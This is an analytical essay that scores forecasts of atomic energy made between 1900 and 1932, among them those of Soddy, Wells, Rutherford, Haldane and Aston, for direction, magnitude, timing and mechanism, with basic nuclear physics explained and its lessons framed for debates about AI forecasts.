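# How forecasts of atomic energy made from 1900 to 1960 turned out, and what they imply for forecasts about AI

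## What counts as a correct forecast of atomic energy

Atomic energy, now usually called nuclear energy, is the energy released when an atom's nucleus changes. The older term goes back to the physicist Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy, who used it in the early 1900s for energy they supposed was locked up in all atoms (Kragh, 2012, *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*). Between 1900 and 1960, scientists, novelists, officials and journalists forecast that this energy would bring power stations, atomic vehicles, an age of plenty, and bombs that could destroy cities. Others, including some of the leading physicists of the day, forecast that none of this would happen.

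Enough time has passed to check most of these forecasts, and the results matter to a current dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Some people dismiss AI forecasts because earlier forecasts about great new technologies failed. Others cite the famous denials of atomic energy to discredit those who doubt AI forecasts. Both arguments depend on which atomic forecasts failed and in what respect, since a forecaster could be right that a bomb would come but wrong about when, how large or by what means. Scoring the forecasts therefore requires some physics, a list of dates and a scoring rule.

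### Where the energy comes from

An atom has a tiny, heavy nucleus surrounded by light, negatively charged electrons. The nucleus consists of positively charged protons and uncharged neutrons. Burning and ordinary explosions rearrange the electrons but don't change the nuclei. Atomic energy comes from rearranging the protons and neutrons, which are held together by much stronger forces.

Radioactive decay was the first such change that anyone studied. Rutherford and Soddy concluded in 1902 that the atoms of a radioactive element turn into atoms of another element at random, at a rate that depends only on the element. If there are N₀ atoms at the start, N₀e^(−λt) remain after a time t, where λ is the element's decay constant. Half are gone after a time of 0.693/λ, the half-life. An old atom is no more likely to decay in the next second than a new one. According to Kragh, Rutherford and Soddy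 estimated that one gram of radium gives off at least 63 kilojoules a year. That is about twice what a gram of coal gives off when it burns, and radium continues to release energy for centuries. But it does so slowly. The true rate is well above their minimum, but still only around a tenth of a watt per gram, and nobody found a way to speed it up. The amount of energy was plainly enormous, and for almost four decades the open question was whether anyone could release it at a useful rate.

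Albert Einstein's equation E = mc² gives the energy (E) equivalent to a mass (m), where c is the speed of light. Because c² is so large, one kilogram of mass corresponds to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. When the products of a nuclear reaction weigh less than the ingredients, the reaction has released the missing mass as energy. No practical reaction converts the whole mass of its fuel. Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most readily, removes about 0.9 grams. A forecaster who assumed total conversion therefore overstated the energy yield of uranium about a thousandfold.

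Nuclei of middling weight, near iron, are the most tightly bound, so energy can be released by joining light nuclei (fusion) or splitting heavy ones (fission). In fusion, four hydrogen atoms weigh a little under 1 percent more than the helium atom they can form, and the lost mass is released as energy. In fission, a uranium nucleus behaves somewhat like a drop of liquid, held together by surface tension against the mutual repulsion of its 92 protons. A neutron that enters can make the drop stretch until the repulsion overcomes the surface tension and the nucleus breaks in two. According to *Nuclear fission* (Mumpower, 2026), each of the roughly 236 protons and neutrons ends up more tightly bound by about 0.9 million electron volts, or about 200 million in all. (An electron volt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt.) Most of this energy becomes the motion of the two fragments,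 which turns to heat as they collide with the surrounding material.

*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how people reacted to the discovery, gives the energy released as a few electron volts in the most energetic chemical reactions, several million in ordinary radioactive processes, and 200 million in the fission of one uranium nucleus. A single fission therefore releases tens of millions of times as much energy as burning one carbon atom. The ratio per kilogram is smaller, because a uranium atom is about twenty times as heavy as a carbon atom. Mumpower puts the energy from the complete fission of one kilogram of uranium-235 at 8.2 × 10¹³ joules, the energy in about 2,700 metric tons of coal.

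The same kilogram releases as much energy as nearly 20,000 tons (20 kilotons) of TNT. A ton of coal releases about seven times as much energy as a ton of TNT, because coal takes its oxygen from the air while TNT has to carry its own. Forecasters used both units, so a figure in tons of coal can't be compared directly with one in tons of TNT. The coal and TNT figures for the kilogram both assume that every nucleus splits, but real bombs and reactors split only part of their fuel.

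### The chain reaction

A process that releases a lot of energy per atom is still useless as fuel if it consumes more energy than it releases overall. Before 1939 physicists could change nuclei only by firing particles at them, and nearly all the particles missed. Natural decay was no more useful, because the decay of one atom did not set off the next.

Fission removed the difficulty because it releases neutrons as well as energy. In one typical case, a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus into barium and krypton and releases three neutrons. The average is about 2.5, according to *The atomic bomb* (2026). If those neutrons split further nuclei, the next generation contains about six neutrons. This process is a chain reaction if each fission sets off at least one more. If every fission led to exactly two others, a single fission would grow to consume a kilogram of uranium-235 in about 81 generations.

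In practice many neutrons escape through the surface or are absorbed by other atoms. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and the rest mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. A chain reaction continues only if each fission causes, on average, at least one more. The smallest amount of material that can sustain one is the critical mass, which determined whether a bomb would fit in an aircraft. A reactor keeps the average at one, while a bomb raises it as far above one as possible for as long as the material stays together.

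### The dates that settle the forecasts

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, when they found barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Two exiled physicists, Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch, explained the result in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (1939), published in February. A companion letter by Frisch, *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment* (1939), gave the energy released by each fission as about 200 million electron volts, calculated separately from the missing mass and from the electrical repulsion between the fragments. Forecasters after early 1939 could therefore base their calculations on a figure that earlier forecasters did not have.

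Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942. The reactor held about 40 tons of uranium metal and oxide in a stack of almost 400 tons of graphite, which slows neutrons and so makes them more likely to split uranium-235. According to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, the reactor produced about half a watt and ran for 28 minutes, with each generation of neutrons 0.06 percent larger than the last. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. It set off its first large fusion explosion in November 1952.

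The start of nuclear electricity is harder to pin to a day:

- **3 September 1948:** a reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, powered a single light bulb, a date that *History of Nuclear power plants* counts as the first.
- **20 December 1951:** Experimental Breeder Reactor I in Idaho lit four bulbs. The next day, by the account in Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's EBR-1 reactor spawned worldwide nuclear industry* (2011), it reached 100 kilowatts, enough for its own electrical equipment.
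- **27 June 1954:** a reactor of about 5 megawatts at Obninsk, in the Soviet Union, began to supply a public grid.
- **17 October 1956:** Britain opened Calder Hall, which World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Essentials* calls the first full-scale nuclear power plant, with four units of 60 megawatts each.
- **1957:** the United States started its first commercial plant of the pressurized-water type, now the commonest design, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania.

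The first and last of these events are nine years apart, so the choice of event can determine whether a forecast counts as correct. The fair approach is to judge each forecast by the event that best fits its wording: a laboratory demonstration, power on a grid, or a plant that sells electricity.

Forecasts of how much atomic energy would matter need a different standard. Reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, which was 9 percent of the world's electricity, according to World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). The share was about 17 percent in the mid-1990s and fell because total electricity supply grew faster than nuclear output. *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), agrees with the industry's figure. It puts renewables and nuclear together at 43 percent of generation in 2025 and renewables alone at 34 percent,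 which leaves 9 percent for nuclear. Electricity is only part of the energy people use, so nuclear power's share of total energy is below 9 percent.

### The scoring rule

The rule below is this reference's own, and its thresholds are a matter of judgment. It has four counts.

| Count | Test | Right | Near | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Did the thing happen or, for a denial, fail to happen? | Yes | – | No |
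| Magnitude | How far was the forecast size from the actual size? | Within a factor of 3 | Within a factor of 10 | Further off |
| Timing | Actual wait divided by forecast wait | From 2/3 to 3/2 | – | Outside that range |
| Mechanism | Did the process that the forecaster named do the work? | Yes | – | No |

Each forecast gets two scores for magnitude, one technical and one social. Technical magnitude is the size of the physical effect, such as energy per gram, explosive yield or generating capacity. Social magnitude is the size of the effect on war, prices, work or wealth. The two scores can differ widely, since a forecaster could know the energy in a gram of uranium to within a few percent and still have no idea what electricity from it would cost. A factor of 3 is a narrow margin compared with the range of quantities in dispute, which ran from a few electron volts to hundreds of millions.

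The timing ratio allows a larger error in years for forecasts that look further ahead. Suppose three forecasters in 1925 were asked when the first atomic bomb would explode. The bomb was twenty years away. A forecast of 1950 gets a ratio of 20/25, or 0.8, and is right. A forecast of 1935 gets 20/10, or 2, and is wrong because the bomb took twice as long as forecast. A forecast of 1955 also misses by ten years, but its ratio is 20/30, exactly 2/3, and just passes. Measuring the error in years instead would rank some forecasters differently.

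We score mechanism separately because forecasters are sometimes right by luck. A forecaster who expected atomic power to come from speeding up the decay of radium had the direction right but did not foresee that reactors would run on uranium fission. This matters when deciding whether to trust such forecasters again.

Many forecasters were vague, writing "soon" instead of a date or "enormous" instead of a quantity. Where a forecaster did not specify a point we judge, we mark it "not stated" and don't guess what they meant. This loses some information, but guessing would be worse, because a reader who knows what happened will nearly always guess in a way that makes the forecaster look too good or too bad.

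Three kinds of statement have a label beside their scores: fiction, because a novelist need not believe the plot; remarks known only from someone's later memory, because hindsight may have improved them; and forecasts that hold only under a stated condition. For example, Rutherford's much-quoted dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933 applied to the means and knowledge then available. Labels can't correct for forgotten forecasts, which were probably duller than the ones that survive.

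### A worked example: Haldane and the moon

A forecast by the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane shows how someone can be right on one count and wrong on another. Haldane (1925), in *Callinicus*, a printed lecture in defence of chemical warfare, argued that chemical explosives could be improved only a little, perhaps by a factor of two. But if people could use the forces inside the atom, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that would save humanity from "complete and peremptory annihilation". He thought this was a long way off, and that the release of atomic energy would still be "an unsolved (though not, I think, an ultimately insoluble) problem" when some successor of his was lecturing to a holiday party on the moon. Badash and colleagues date the remark to 1924.

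On direction Haldane was right. He held that the problem had a solution, and it did.

He gave no year, so a timing ratio can't be calculated and the entry for timing is "not stated". He did give an order of events, but it was wrong. The first bomb exploded 21 years after he spoke. The first people landed on the moon 24 years after that, in July 1969, and nobody has yet taken a holiday there. The order is still wrong if he meant any travel to the moon, because Calder Hall and Shippingport were also running more than a decade before the landing.

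Technical magnitude is also "not stated", since he put no figure on the energy. Social magnitude is harder to score. He expected the ability to use these forces to lead to annihilation, and it has not done so in 81 years with atomic weapons, so he is wrong so far. A defender could reply that he was describing a capacity for destruction, and that the large arsenals of the Cold War came much closer to it than the bombs of 1945 did. The text allows that reading, though his words about what could "save humanity" fit it poorly.

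Haldane's reasoning about mechanism was the most careful part of his forecast, but it led him to the wrong conclusion. He argued that experimenters could only bombard nuclei with particles of which perhaps one in a million hit, which he compared to firing keys at a safe door from a machine-gun a mile away. To bring the gun closer or improve the aim, they would need apparatus as small as the atom itself, which no chemist could build. This was a sound account of the methods of 1924, but he did not foresee a reaction that supplies its own projectiles. In a chain reaction, splitting nuclei release neutrons in the midst of other nuclei, which do not repel them because neutrons carry no charge, so experimenters did not need to improve their aim. James Chadwick identified the neutron in 1932, eight years after Haldane's remark, and Fermi's team later used neutrons to run a chain reaction in an apparatus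 the size of a house, not an atom.

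## 1900 to 1919: forecasts drawn from radium

In 1903 the French physicist Pierre Curie and his colleague Albert Laborde found that radium keeps itself slightly warmer than its surroundings. In his Nobel lecture, *Radioactive substances, especially radium*, Curie (1905) put the heat at about 100 calories per gram per hour, enough to melt more than the radium's own weight of ice every hour. The radium gave off this heat for years without any visible change.

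The Curies offered two explanations for radium's energy in 1899 and 1900. Radium might absorb energy from an unknown radiation that crosses space, or it might supply the energy itself, in which case it had to be slowly turning into something else. Rutherford and Soddy's theory that atoms break up at random placed the source inside the radium. Kragh describes the Paris physicists as reluctant to commit to this theory, though by 1905 Curie was calling it the more fruitful explanation.

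The theory made it possible to calculate how much energy radium would release before it ran out. In *The Interpretation of Radium*, based on his popular lectures in Glasgow, Soddy (1909) gave radium an average life of 2,500 years. At Curie's rate, a gram would give off about 2.2 billion calories over that life, about 300,000 times as much as burning a gram of coal. The modern figure for complete decay to lead is about 500,000 times, so the method was sound, although Soddy's own figure of two million times was too high.

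But nobody could make radium release the energy faster. Heat and pressure did not change the rate of decay. Soddy wrote that "we have no hint of how even to begin the quest" for artificial transmutation, the deliberate changing of one element into another.

Forecasters also extended the result from radium to other elements. Rutherford argued in his 1904 textbook that other elements probably held similar stores of energy, because the radioactive elements had no special chemical features apart from their high atomic weights. Soddy added that radium closely resembles barium, strontium and calcium, which are not radioactive. The argument was reasonable, and Kragh notes that it gained support in 1906, when Norman Campbell showed that potassium and rubidium are weakly radioactive. But forecasters were wrong to hope that any matter could serve as fuel, because tightly bound nuclei such as iron have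 almost no energy to release.

### Lamps and motor cars

The earliest forecast dates from 1900, before anyone had measured the heat radium gives off. Badash and colleagues recount that the American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton asked whether disks of radium would light bicycles, and whether radioactive substances would become the cheapest light "for certain purposes". Radium never lit bicycles, but manufacturers did use it to make watch dials glow. Bolton was only asking questions, so he deserves little credit or blame for how they turned out.

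After Curie and Laborde's measurement, newspapers went further, claiming that the energy in a gram of radium could raise 500 tons a mile high and that an ounce could drive a fifty-horsepower car around the earth at thirty miles an hour.

The arithmetic behind both claims is correct. Lifting 500 tons by a mile takes about 8 billion joules, and a gram of radium releases about 15 billion as it decays to lead. The car's engine would deliver about 110 billion joules over the 830-hour journey. An ounce of radium holds about 430 billion, which would be enough even if much of the energy were wasted.

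Radium releases its energy too slowly to power the engine. An ounce gives off 3 or 4 watts, and the engine needs about 37,000. At its natural rate of decay, the ounce would take roughly a thousand years to release the energy needed for the trip. Radium was also scarce. The Spectator's *The Interpretation of Radium*, a 1913 review of Soddy's book, pointed out that all the world's laboratories and hospitals together did not yet have an ounce.

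### The missing detonator

If something could speed up the decay, the same energy would make an explosive. Soddy wrote in 1903 that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", possibly waiting only for a suitable detonator to return it to chaos. In the same year Rutherford playfully suggested to a colleague that, with the right detonator, a wave of disintegration might turn the whole globe into helium or similar gases. The colleague published the remark and called it a nightmare. (The American physicist Robert Millikan was still attacking Soddy for starting such fears a quarter of a century later.)

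No such detonator exists, because only a few heavy materials can sustain a fission chain reaction and most of the earth's crust would absorb the neutrons. Soddy himself soon recognized the difficulty, explaining in lectures after his return to England in 1903 that radioactive atoms differ from chemical explosives because the break-up of one atom does not set off the next.

Pierre Curie's Nobel lecture only loosely supports the way it is often read, as another early warning of the bomb. He said that radium could become very dangerous "in criminal hands" just after describing its effects on the body. A small sample carried in a pocket for a few hours causes a sore two weeks later, he said, and longer exposure could lead to paralysis and death. He then compared radium with Alfred Nobel's explosives, which had done useful work and had also served "great criminals who are leading the peoples towards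 war". The comparison is about the misuse of knowledge in general, and Curie did not forecast an atomic explosive. He closed by saying he believed humanity would draw more good than harm from new discoveries, which is too broad to score.

The British chemist William Ramsay was more specific in his 1911 presidential address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He said radium would be an "undreamt-of explosive" if it released its energy as fast as gun-cotton, and a useful source of power if people could control the rate. He warned that radium was too scarce to justify high hopes. But if someone found a catalyst that sped up change in elements thought to be permanent, he said, the whole future of the human race would change.

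Nobody has found the kind of catalyst Ramsay's forecast depended on, so strictly speaking the forecast remains untested. But he was right that one source of energy could provide both a bomb and a power station, depending on how fast the energy was released, and he was right not to expect either from radium.

### Soddy's lectures become Wells's novel

Soddy shifted attention from radium to uranium, which was far more plentiful. He showed his Glasgow audience a bottle that held about fourteen ounces of uranium, worth about £1, and told them it contained the energy of some 900 tons of coal. The complete decay of that much uranium would release the energy of about 270 tons. Complete fission, which nobody had yet imagined, would release the energy of about 1,050 tons, so Soddy's overestimate for decay was accidentally close to the correct figure for fission.

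Soddy expected people to learn to release this energy, but said the day was "no doubt, far off". His best-known picture of plenty comes from a stranger part of the book, where he speculated that a forgotten race had once mastered transmutation. Such a race could have watered deserts, thawed the poles and turned the world into a Garden of Eden. He suggested that a single mistake might then have thrown the race back into barbarism, which would explain the legend of the Fall of Man.

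Wells (1914) dedicated *The World Set Free* to Soddy's book and acknowledged that the novel owed "long passages" to that book's eleventh chapter. In the novel, a professor in Edinburgh holds up a bottle of uranium oxide worth about a pound, compares atomic energy with the discovery of fire, and looks forward to a new Eden. The bottle holds the energy of 160 tons of coal, the lower figure in Soddy's third edition of 1912, as quoted by Strub (2005) in *Soddy, Wells und die Atombombe*, a physicist's comparison of the two books. Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time*, a notice from May 1914, named Soddy's book as the inspiration for the bomb.

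Wells moved Eden from the lost past to the future and replaced "far off" with dates. In the novel, a chemist called Holsten first makes atoms release their energy in 1933, using a speck of bismuth. Atomic engines enter power stations in 1953, and atomic bombs fall on Paris and Berlin in 1956. (One sentence has atomic aeroplanes on sale in 1943, apparently a slip.)

Measured from 1914, all three dates pass the timing test. Holsten's discovery best matches the discovery of fission in 1938, which gives a ratio of 24/19, or 1.26. Using the first chain reaction in 1942 instead would raise the ratio to 1.47, still just inside the limit. For power stations, Obninsk began supplying a public grid in 1954, which gives 40/39, or 1.03. For bombs, 1945 gives 31/42, or 0.74. But Wells got the order wrong, because he put engines three years before bombs.

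This is the most accurate timing of any forecast from the period, but Wells claimed little for it. In a preface of 1921 he called himself "rather a slow prophet" and admitted that he had not wanted to shock sceptical readers. He had set the war late partly to give his chemist time to make the discovery, and he remarked that 1956, "or for that matter 2056", might be none too late. Because he chose the dates partly to suit the plot, their accuracy is weak evidence that he knew how long the work would take.

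His bombs are less like the real ones. They contain Carolinum, an artificial element with a half-life of seventeen days. An airman bites off a stud to let in air, which activates a substance called the "inducive", and drops the bomb. It burrows into the ground and burns like a small volcano for weeks, months or years, whereas a real bomb releases nearly all its energy in about a millionth of a second. Wells's bomb is a black sphere two feet across. At the density of uranium it would weigh more than two tons, far too much for the airman to lift over the side of his aeroplane as he does in the story.

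Strub credits Wells with foreseeing that atomic weapons would leave the ground radioactive, though real weapons do this through fallout, not a continuing explosion. He also notes that Carolinum resembles plutonium, the artificial element in the Nagasaki bomb. Strub concludes that Wells foresaw neither fission nor the chain reaction. That is right, although the inducive resembles the neutrons in a chain reaction in one respect. As the outer layer of Carolinum decays, it releases more inducive, which spreads the decay inward. The physicist Leo Szilard, who later worked out a real chain reaction, read the novel in 1932.

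Wells's atomic engines also have a modest real counterpart. Strub points out that spacecraft such as Cassini have drawn electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium-238. Their designers did not need to speed up the decay because they chose a material that decays fairly quickly. These generators supply small amounts of power where sunlight is weak, far less than Wells had in mind.

The novel devotes much more space to the social effects of atomic energy than to the physics. Atomic cars run 37 miles for a penny. Patent-holders earn enormous dividends while investments in coal and oil collapse, and millions of miners, steelworkers and labourers lose their jobs. Gold, a waste product of the engines, loses its value. In 1955 the American suicide rate reaches four times the previous record. Wells blames governments because none had tried to estimate the disruption or planned how to share the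 new wealth. War follows, and afterwards a world government takes control of the dangerous material.

Almost none of this happened. Reactors never powered cars or put coal mines out of business, and their electricity was not cheap enough to ruin other industries. No world government followed the Second World War, and the great powers have never fought the atomic war that Wells described. He also expected that "any little body of malcontents" would be able to use the new explosives, and that a handbag could hold enough energy to wreck half a city. So far, only a state has used an atomic bomb. He was right that aircraft would drop atomic bombs on cities, and that a single bomb could devastate a city's centre.

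### Soddy's warning of 1915

By 1915 Soddy was less hopeful. In public lectures during the First World War, he argued that atomic energy might prevent a future fuel shortage but would more probably lead to mass annihilation. He thought someone might find a way to release in an instant the energy that radioactive materials give off over billions of years, but he didn't say when this might happen.

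Sclove (1989), in *From Alchemy to Atomic War*, asks why Soddy saw this when others with the same scientific knowledge did not pursue it. He answers that Soddy drew on alchemy, religion, politics and science fiction as well as physics, and cared about the subject in a way that his colleagues did not.

According to Sclove, Soddy dismissed alchemy as a "mental aberration" in lectures at McGill University in Montreal during 1900 and 1901. He then learned of the new ideas that atoms have parts and that elements might evolve from one another inside stars. After more historical reading, he wrote an unpublished essay declaring transmutation the true goal of chemistry. That autumn he and Rutherford began to study a gas given off by thorium, and Soddy realized that thorium was transmuting itself. Sclove argues that Soddy wrote the essay before this discovery, and so felt he had taken a great step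 towards a goal he had already set himself.

The practical concerns came later. Soddy's first popular article on the uses of radium, in July 1903, was mostly about medicine and industry and mentioned artificial transmutation only in its last paragraph. By 1906 he considered power the most important application. Britons had worried for decades about running out of coal. George Beilby, an industrial chemist who campaigned for the efficient use of fuel, had created Soddy's post at Glasgow and later became his father-in-law. Sclove suggests that Soddy's belief in a lost atomic civilization then strengthened his conviction that the problem could be solved. Wells's novel may have influenced him in turn, since it appeared the year before the warning.

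This explains why Soddy kept returning to atomic energy better than it explains why he was right. Sclove concedes that the evidence for the order of events in 1901 is not conclusive. The idea of a lost civilization gave Soddy confidence but no evidence, and it also inspired his failed forecast of thawed poles and green deserts. A study of one forecaster can't show whether an interest in myth generally improves foresight. Politics and the fear of a coal shortage are more persuasive explanations, because they gave Soddy reasons to ask what people would do with the energy.

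### Rutherford's doubts and the figures of 1915 to 1919

Rutherford had the same physics and drew more cautious conclusions. In a lecture to the US National Academy of Sciences in April 1914, he said that decay was spontaneous and that every attempt to alter its rate had failed. The control of decay that Wells had imagined did "not at present seem at all promising". He was right about this, since neither bombs nor power stations depend on speeding up natural decay. He would have been wrong to deny that atomic energy was possible at all, but he did not go that far. In February 1916 he acknowledged that scientists wanted to release the energy at will, and hoped that they would not succeed until people had learned to live in peace.

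He was more dismissive in a letter to his friend Arthur Smithells, a chemist. If atomic disintegration were feasible, he wrote, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". This is a good argument against the fear that a spark could ignite the whole earth, because natural processes have had billions of years to produce one, but it is a poor argument against a reactor, which depends on an arrangement of materials that rarely occurs in nature. In 1972 French scientists found a natural example at Oklo, in Gabon, where a uranium deposit had sustained a chain reaction about two billion years ago.

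In 1919, the engineer Charles Parsons used his presidential address to the British Association to warn of the sudden release of radium's energy, which he put at 2.5 million times that of the same weight of TNT. The physicist Oliver Lodge, more optimistic that year, looked forward to a fuel made from ordinary matter that left no ash, dirt or smoke, though he accepted that it might occasionally explode. Nuclear reactors make no smoke, but they leave radioactive waste, and a few have exploded.

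The comparison below checks Parsons's number, Soddy's 1915 claim that a pound of matter equals 150 tons of dynamite, and Rutherford's 1916 claim that a pound holds the energy of a hundred million pounds of coal. It counts dynamite as equal to TNT and assumes all the material reacts.

| Claim | Against complete decay of radium | Against complete fission of uranium-235 | Against complete conversion of mass |
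|---|---|---|---|
| Soddy: 150 tons of dynamite per pound | 11 times too low | 60 times too low | 64,000 times too low |
| Parsons: 2.5 million times TNT | 1.4 times too low | 8 times too low | 8,600 times too low |
| Rutherford: 100 million times coal | 200 times too high | 37 times too high | 30 times too low |

Parsons was describing radium, and his figure was nearly right. Soddy's reference to thousands of millions of years suggests that he meant uranium, for which his figure was about 15 times too low. His figure also conflicts with his statement at the time that radioactive change gives nearly a million times as much energy as had ever been obtained from the same weight of matter, which would make a pound worth at least 400 tons of dynamite. He may have reused his estimate of 160 tons of coal without converting it to dynamite. Rutherford's figure matches none of the three processes,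 since it is far above the energy from fission and far below that from complete conversion.

The scores below for technical magnitude are relative to the energy source each forecaster named, because mechanism has its own column. Curie is absent because he made no forecast specific enough to score.

| Forecast | Direction | Technical magnitude | Social magnitude | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
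| Bolton, 1900 (questions) | Right for dials, wrong for bicycles | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Right for dials |
| Soddy, 1903 (a possibility) | Wrong | Not stated | Wrong | Not stated | Wrong |
| Newspapers, 1903 | Wrong | Right | Not stated | Not stated | Wrong |
| Soddy, 1909 | Right | Near | Wrong | Not stated | Wrong |
| Ramsay, 1911 (conditional) | Untested | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Wrong |
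| Wells, 1914 (fiction) | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Rutherford, 1914 (on control of decay) | Right | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Right |
| Soddy, 1915 | Right | Wrong | Wrong so far | Not stated | Wrong |
| Rutherford, 1916 (a hope) | Not stated | Wrong | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Parsons, 1919 | Right | Right | Not stated | Not stated | Wrong |
| Lodge, 1919 | Right | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

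## 1920 to 1932: forecasts drawn from the weights of atoms

The early forecasters had calculated radium's energy by measuring the heat it gave off. From 1920, scientists could compare the weights of atoms before and after a process to calculate its energy, even if nobody had seen the process happen.

The weights came from Francis Aston of the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. In *Isotopes and Atomic Weights*, Aston (1920) described an instrument that used electric and magnetic fields to bend a beam of charged atoms onto a photographic plate. Atoms of different mass left lines in different places, and Aston found each mass by comparing its line with those of known atoms. As far as he could tell, nearly every kind of atom had a whole-number weight on a scale where oxygen weighs 16. Hydrogen was the exception, at 1.008.

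Four hydrogen atoms weigh 4.032, while a helium atom weighs almost exactly 4. Physicists already believed that a helium atom contained the same particles as four hydrogen atoms, packed more tightly. If four hydrogen atoms joined to make one of helium, about 0.8 percent of their mass would have to leave as energy. Modern weights give 0.71 percent, which by E = mc² is 6.4 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram of hydrogen, nearly eight times as much as the complete fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases. But nobody could tell from the weights how to make the atoms join, or how quickly they would join.

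### Eddington and the stars

The astronomer Arthur Eddington needed a source of energy like this one. The sun's heat was usually explained by slow contraction, which made the sun only about 20 million years old. In *The Internal Constitution of the Stars*, an August address to the British Association, Eddington (1920) tested this idea on Delta Cephei, a star that brightens and fades about every five days. If contraction supplied the star's heat, this cycle would shorten by 40 seconds a year. Observations going back to 1785 showed a change of about a tenth of a second a year at most, so the star needed a supply that would last some 400 times longer than contraction could provide.

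Eddington suggested that stars turn hydrogen into helium. He estimated the loss of mass at 1 part in 120 (the correct figure is 1 in 140) and calculated that a star would have enough heat even if only 5 percent of it were hydrogen. That much hydrogen would keep the sun shining for about 5 billion years, and the sun is mostly hydrogen. Rutherford had recently broken up nitrogen atoms at the Cavendish, and Eddington remarked that what was possible there "may not be too difficult in the sun". *Eddington in Cardiff 100 years ago today*, by the physicist Bernard Schutz (2020), calls this the first proposal that fusion powers the stars. Badash and colleagues say only that Eddington was among the first.

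Astronomers soon moved away from the idea. *Eddington on Stars* (1927), a review of a book by Eddington, reported that fusion now seemed to release slightly too little energy to keep a star shining for its whole life. Eddington had come to prefer the idea that electrons and protons destroy each other, releasing all their mass as energy. The physicists Robert Atkinson and Fritz Houtermans revived the idea of fusion in 1929, when they calculated that light nuclei could join at the temperatures inside stars. Others worked out the detailed reactions in the late 1930s.

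Eddington said much less about human use. He told his audience that if the stars ran on this energy, "our dream of controlling this latent power" came a little nearer, whether for the well-being of the human race "or for its suicide". He gave no date, quantity or method. FuseNet's *Content Spotlight*, from a European network for fusion education, describes the address as containing the vaguest outline of a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot gas in a magnetic field. That reading is generous, since Eddington described no machine. A star's enormous mass holds its gas together by gravity, so the example of the stars showed that the reaction was possible but not that people could run it.

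### Aston's pint of water

Aston was bolder. In a 1922 lecture that Badash and colleagues quote, he said that releasing and controlling atomic energy might be the human race's greatest achievement, and that turning the hydrogen in one pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back at full speed.

The claim can be checked using the ship's power and crossing time. Horseman (2024), a presentation on the engineering of the Cunard liners, gives the specified power as 68,000 horsepower. *An Ocean Greyhound*, a newspaper article on the ship's later career, gives the time of a record run between New York and Queenstown, Ireland, as 4 days, 10 hours and 41 minutes.

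| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Water in a British pint | 568 grams |
| Hydrogen in the water (11.2 percent by weight) | 63.6 grams |
| Mass lost when it becomes helium (0.71 percent) | 0.45 grams |
| Energy released | 4.1 × 10¹³ joules |
| Engine power | 51 megawatts |
| Time for two crossings | 213 hours |
| Energy the engines deliver | 3.9 × 10¹³ joules |

The pint is just enough if 96 percent of the energy reaches the propeller shafts, or 86 percent using the less exact atomic weights of 1922. No steam engine comes close to either efficiency. A modern nuclear power station turns about a third of its heat into electricity, and at that efficiency the *Mauretania* would need nearly three pints. Aston's figure is still just within a factor of 3, so his technical magnitude is right.

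According to the Dunstan Times's *Miracles of the Mighty Atom* (1922), Aston also said that the hydrogen in a tablespoonful of water would yield 200,000 kilowatt-hours. That is the energy from one gram of hydrogen, the amount in about nine grams of water, so he slightly understated the yield of a full tablespoon.

The weak point in Aston's forecast is the fuel. Ordinary hydrogen fuses so slowly that an average nucleus at the centre of the sun takes billions of years to do it, and the sun shines brightly only because it is so large. Hydrogen bombs instead fuse heavy forms of hydrogen, heated by a fission bomb. Experimental reactors use the same forms, but no fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid. Deuterium, the heavy form found in water, accounts for only about one hydrogen atom in 6,400, and Aston could not have allowed for it because nobody identified it until the end of 1931.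 If all the deuterium in a pint of water fused as completely as possible, it would drive the *Mauretania* for a little over two minutes.

The fusion of hydrogen into helium powers the stars, and a modified form of it supplies part of the energy of the largest bombs, but no one has yet used it to generate useful power. Forecasts that relied on fusion therefore get separate scores for bombs and for power, because a single "right" or "wrong" would hide the difference.

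Aston wrongly expected "literally no limit" to what people could achieve with so much energy, but he correctly dismissed the possibility that the reaction would spread through all the water on earth and turn the planet into a new star. A newspaper writer had proposed suppressing research that might release atomic energy, and Aston compared this to the grumbling of "elderly and apelike" ancestors about the dangers of fire. The comparison was unfair, because the writer might have been worried about weapons, which would be dangerous even if the reaction could not spread through the oceans.

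### A century or a few years

The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky (1922) took weapons seriously. He wrote in the foreword to a collection of his essays that people would soon control atomic energy and be able to build their lives as they wished. He said this might come in the next few years or in a century, but that it clearly had to come. He asked whether people were mature enough to use it for good and not for self-destruction, and he told scientists to feel responsible for the consequences of their discoveries.

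The first bomb exploded 23 years later and the first reactor supplied a grid after 32. Both fell within Vernadsky's range of a few years to a hundred, which was wide enough to include nearly any outcome. Because the range gives no specific wait to compare with the real one, we record his timing as "not stated". He deserves credit for admitting how little he knew about the date while committing himself on the direction. He was confident that science would "inevitably" deliver the energy, but he gave no mechanism, at least in this text.

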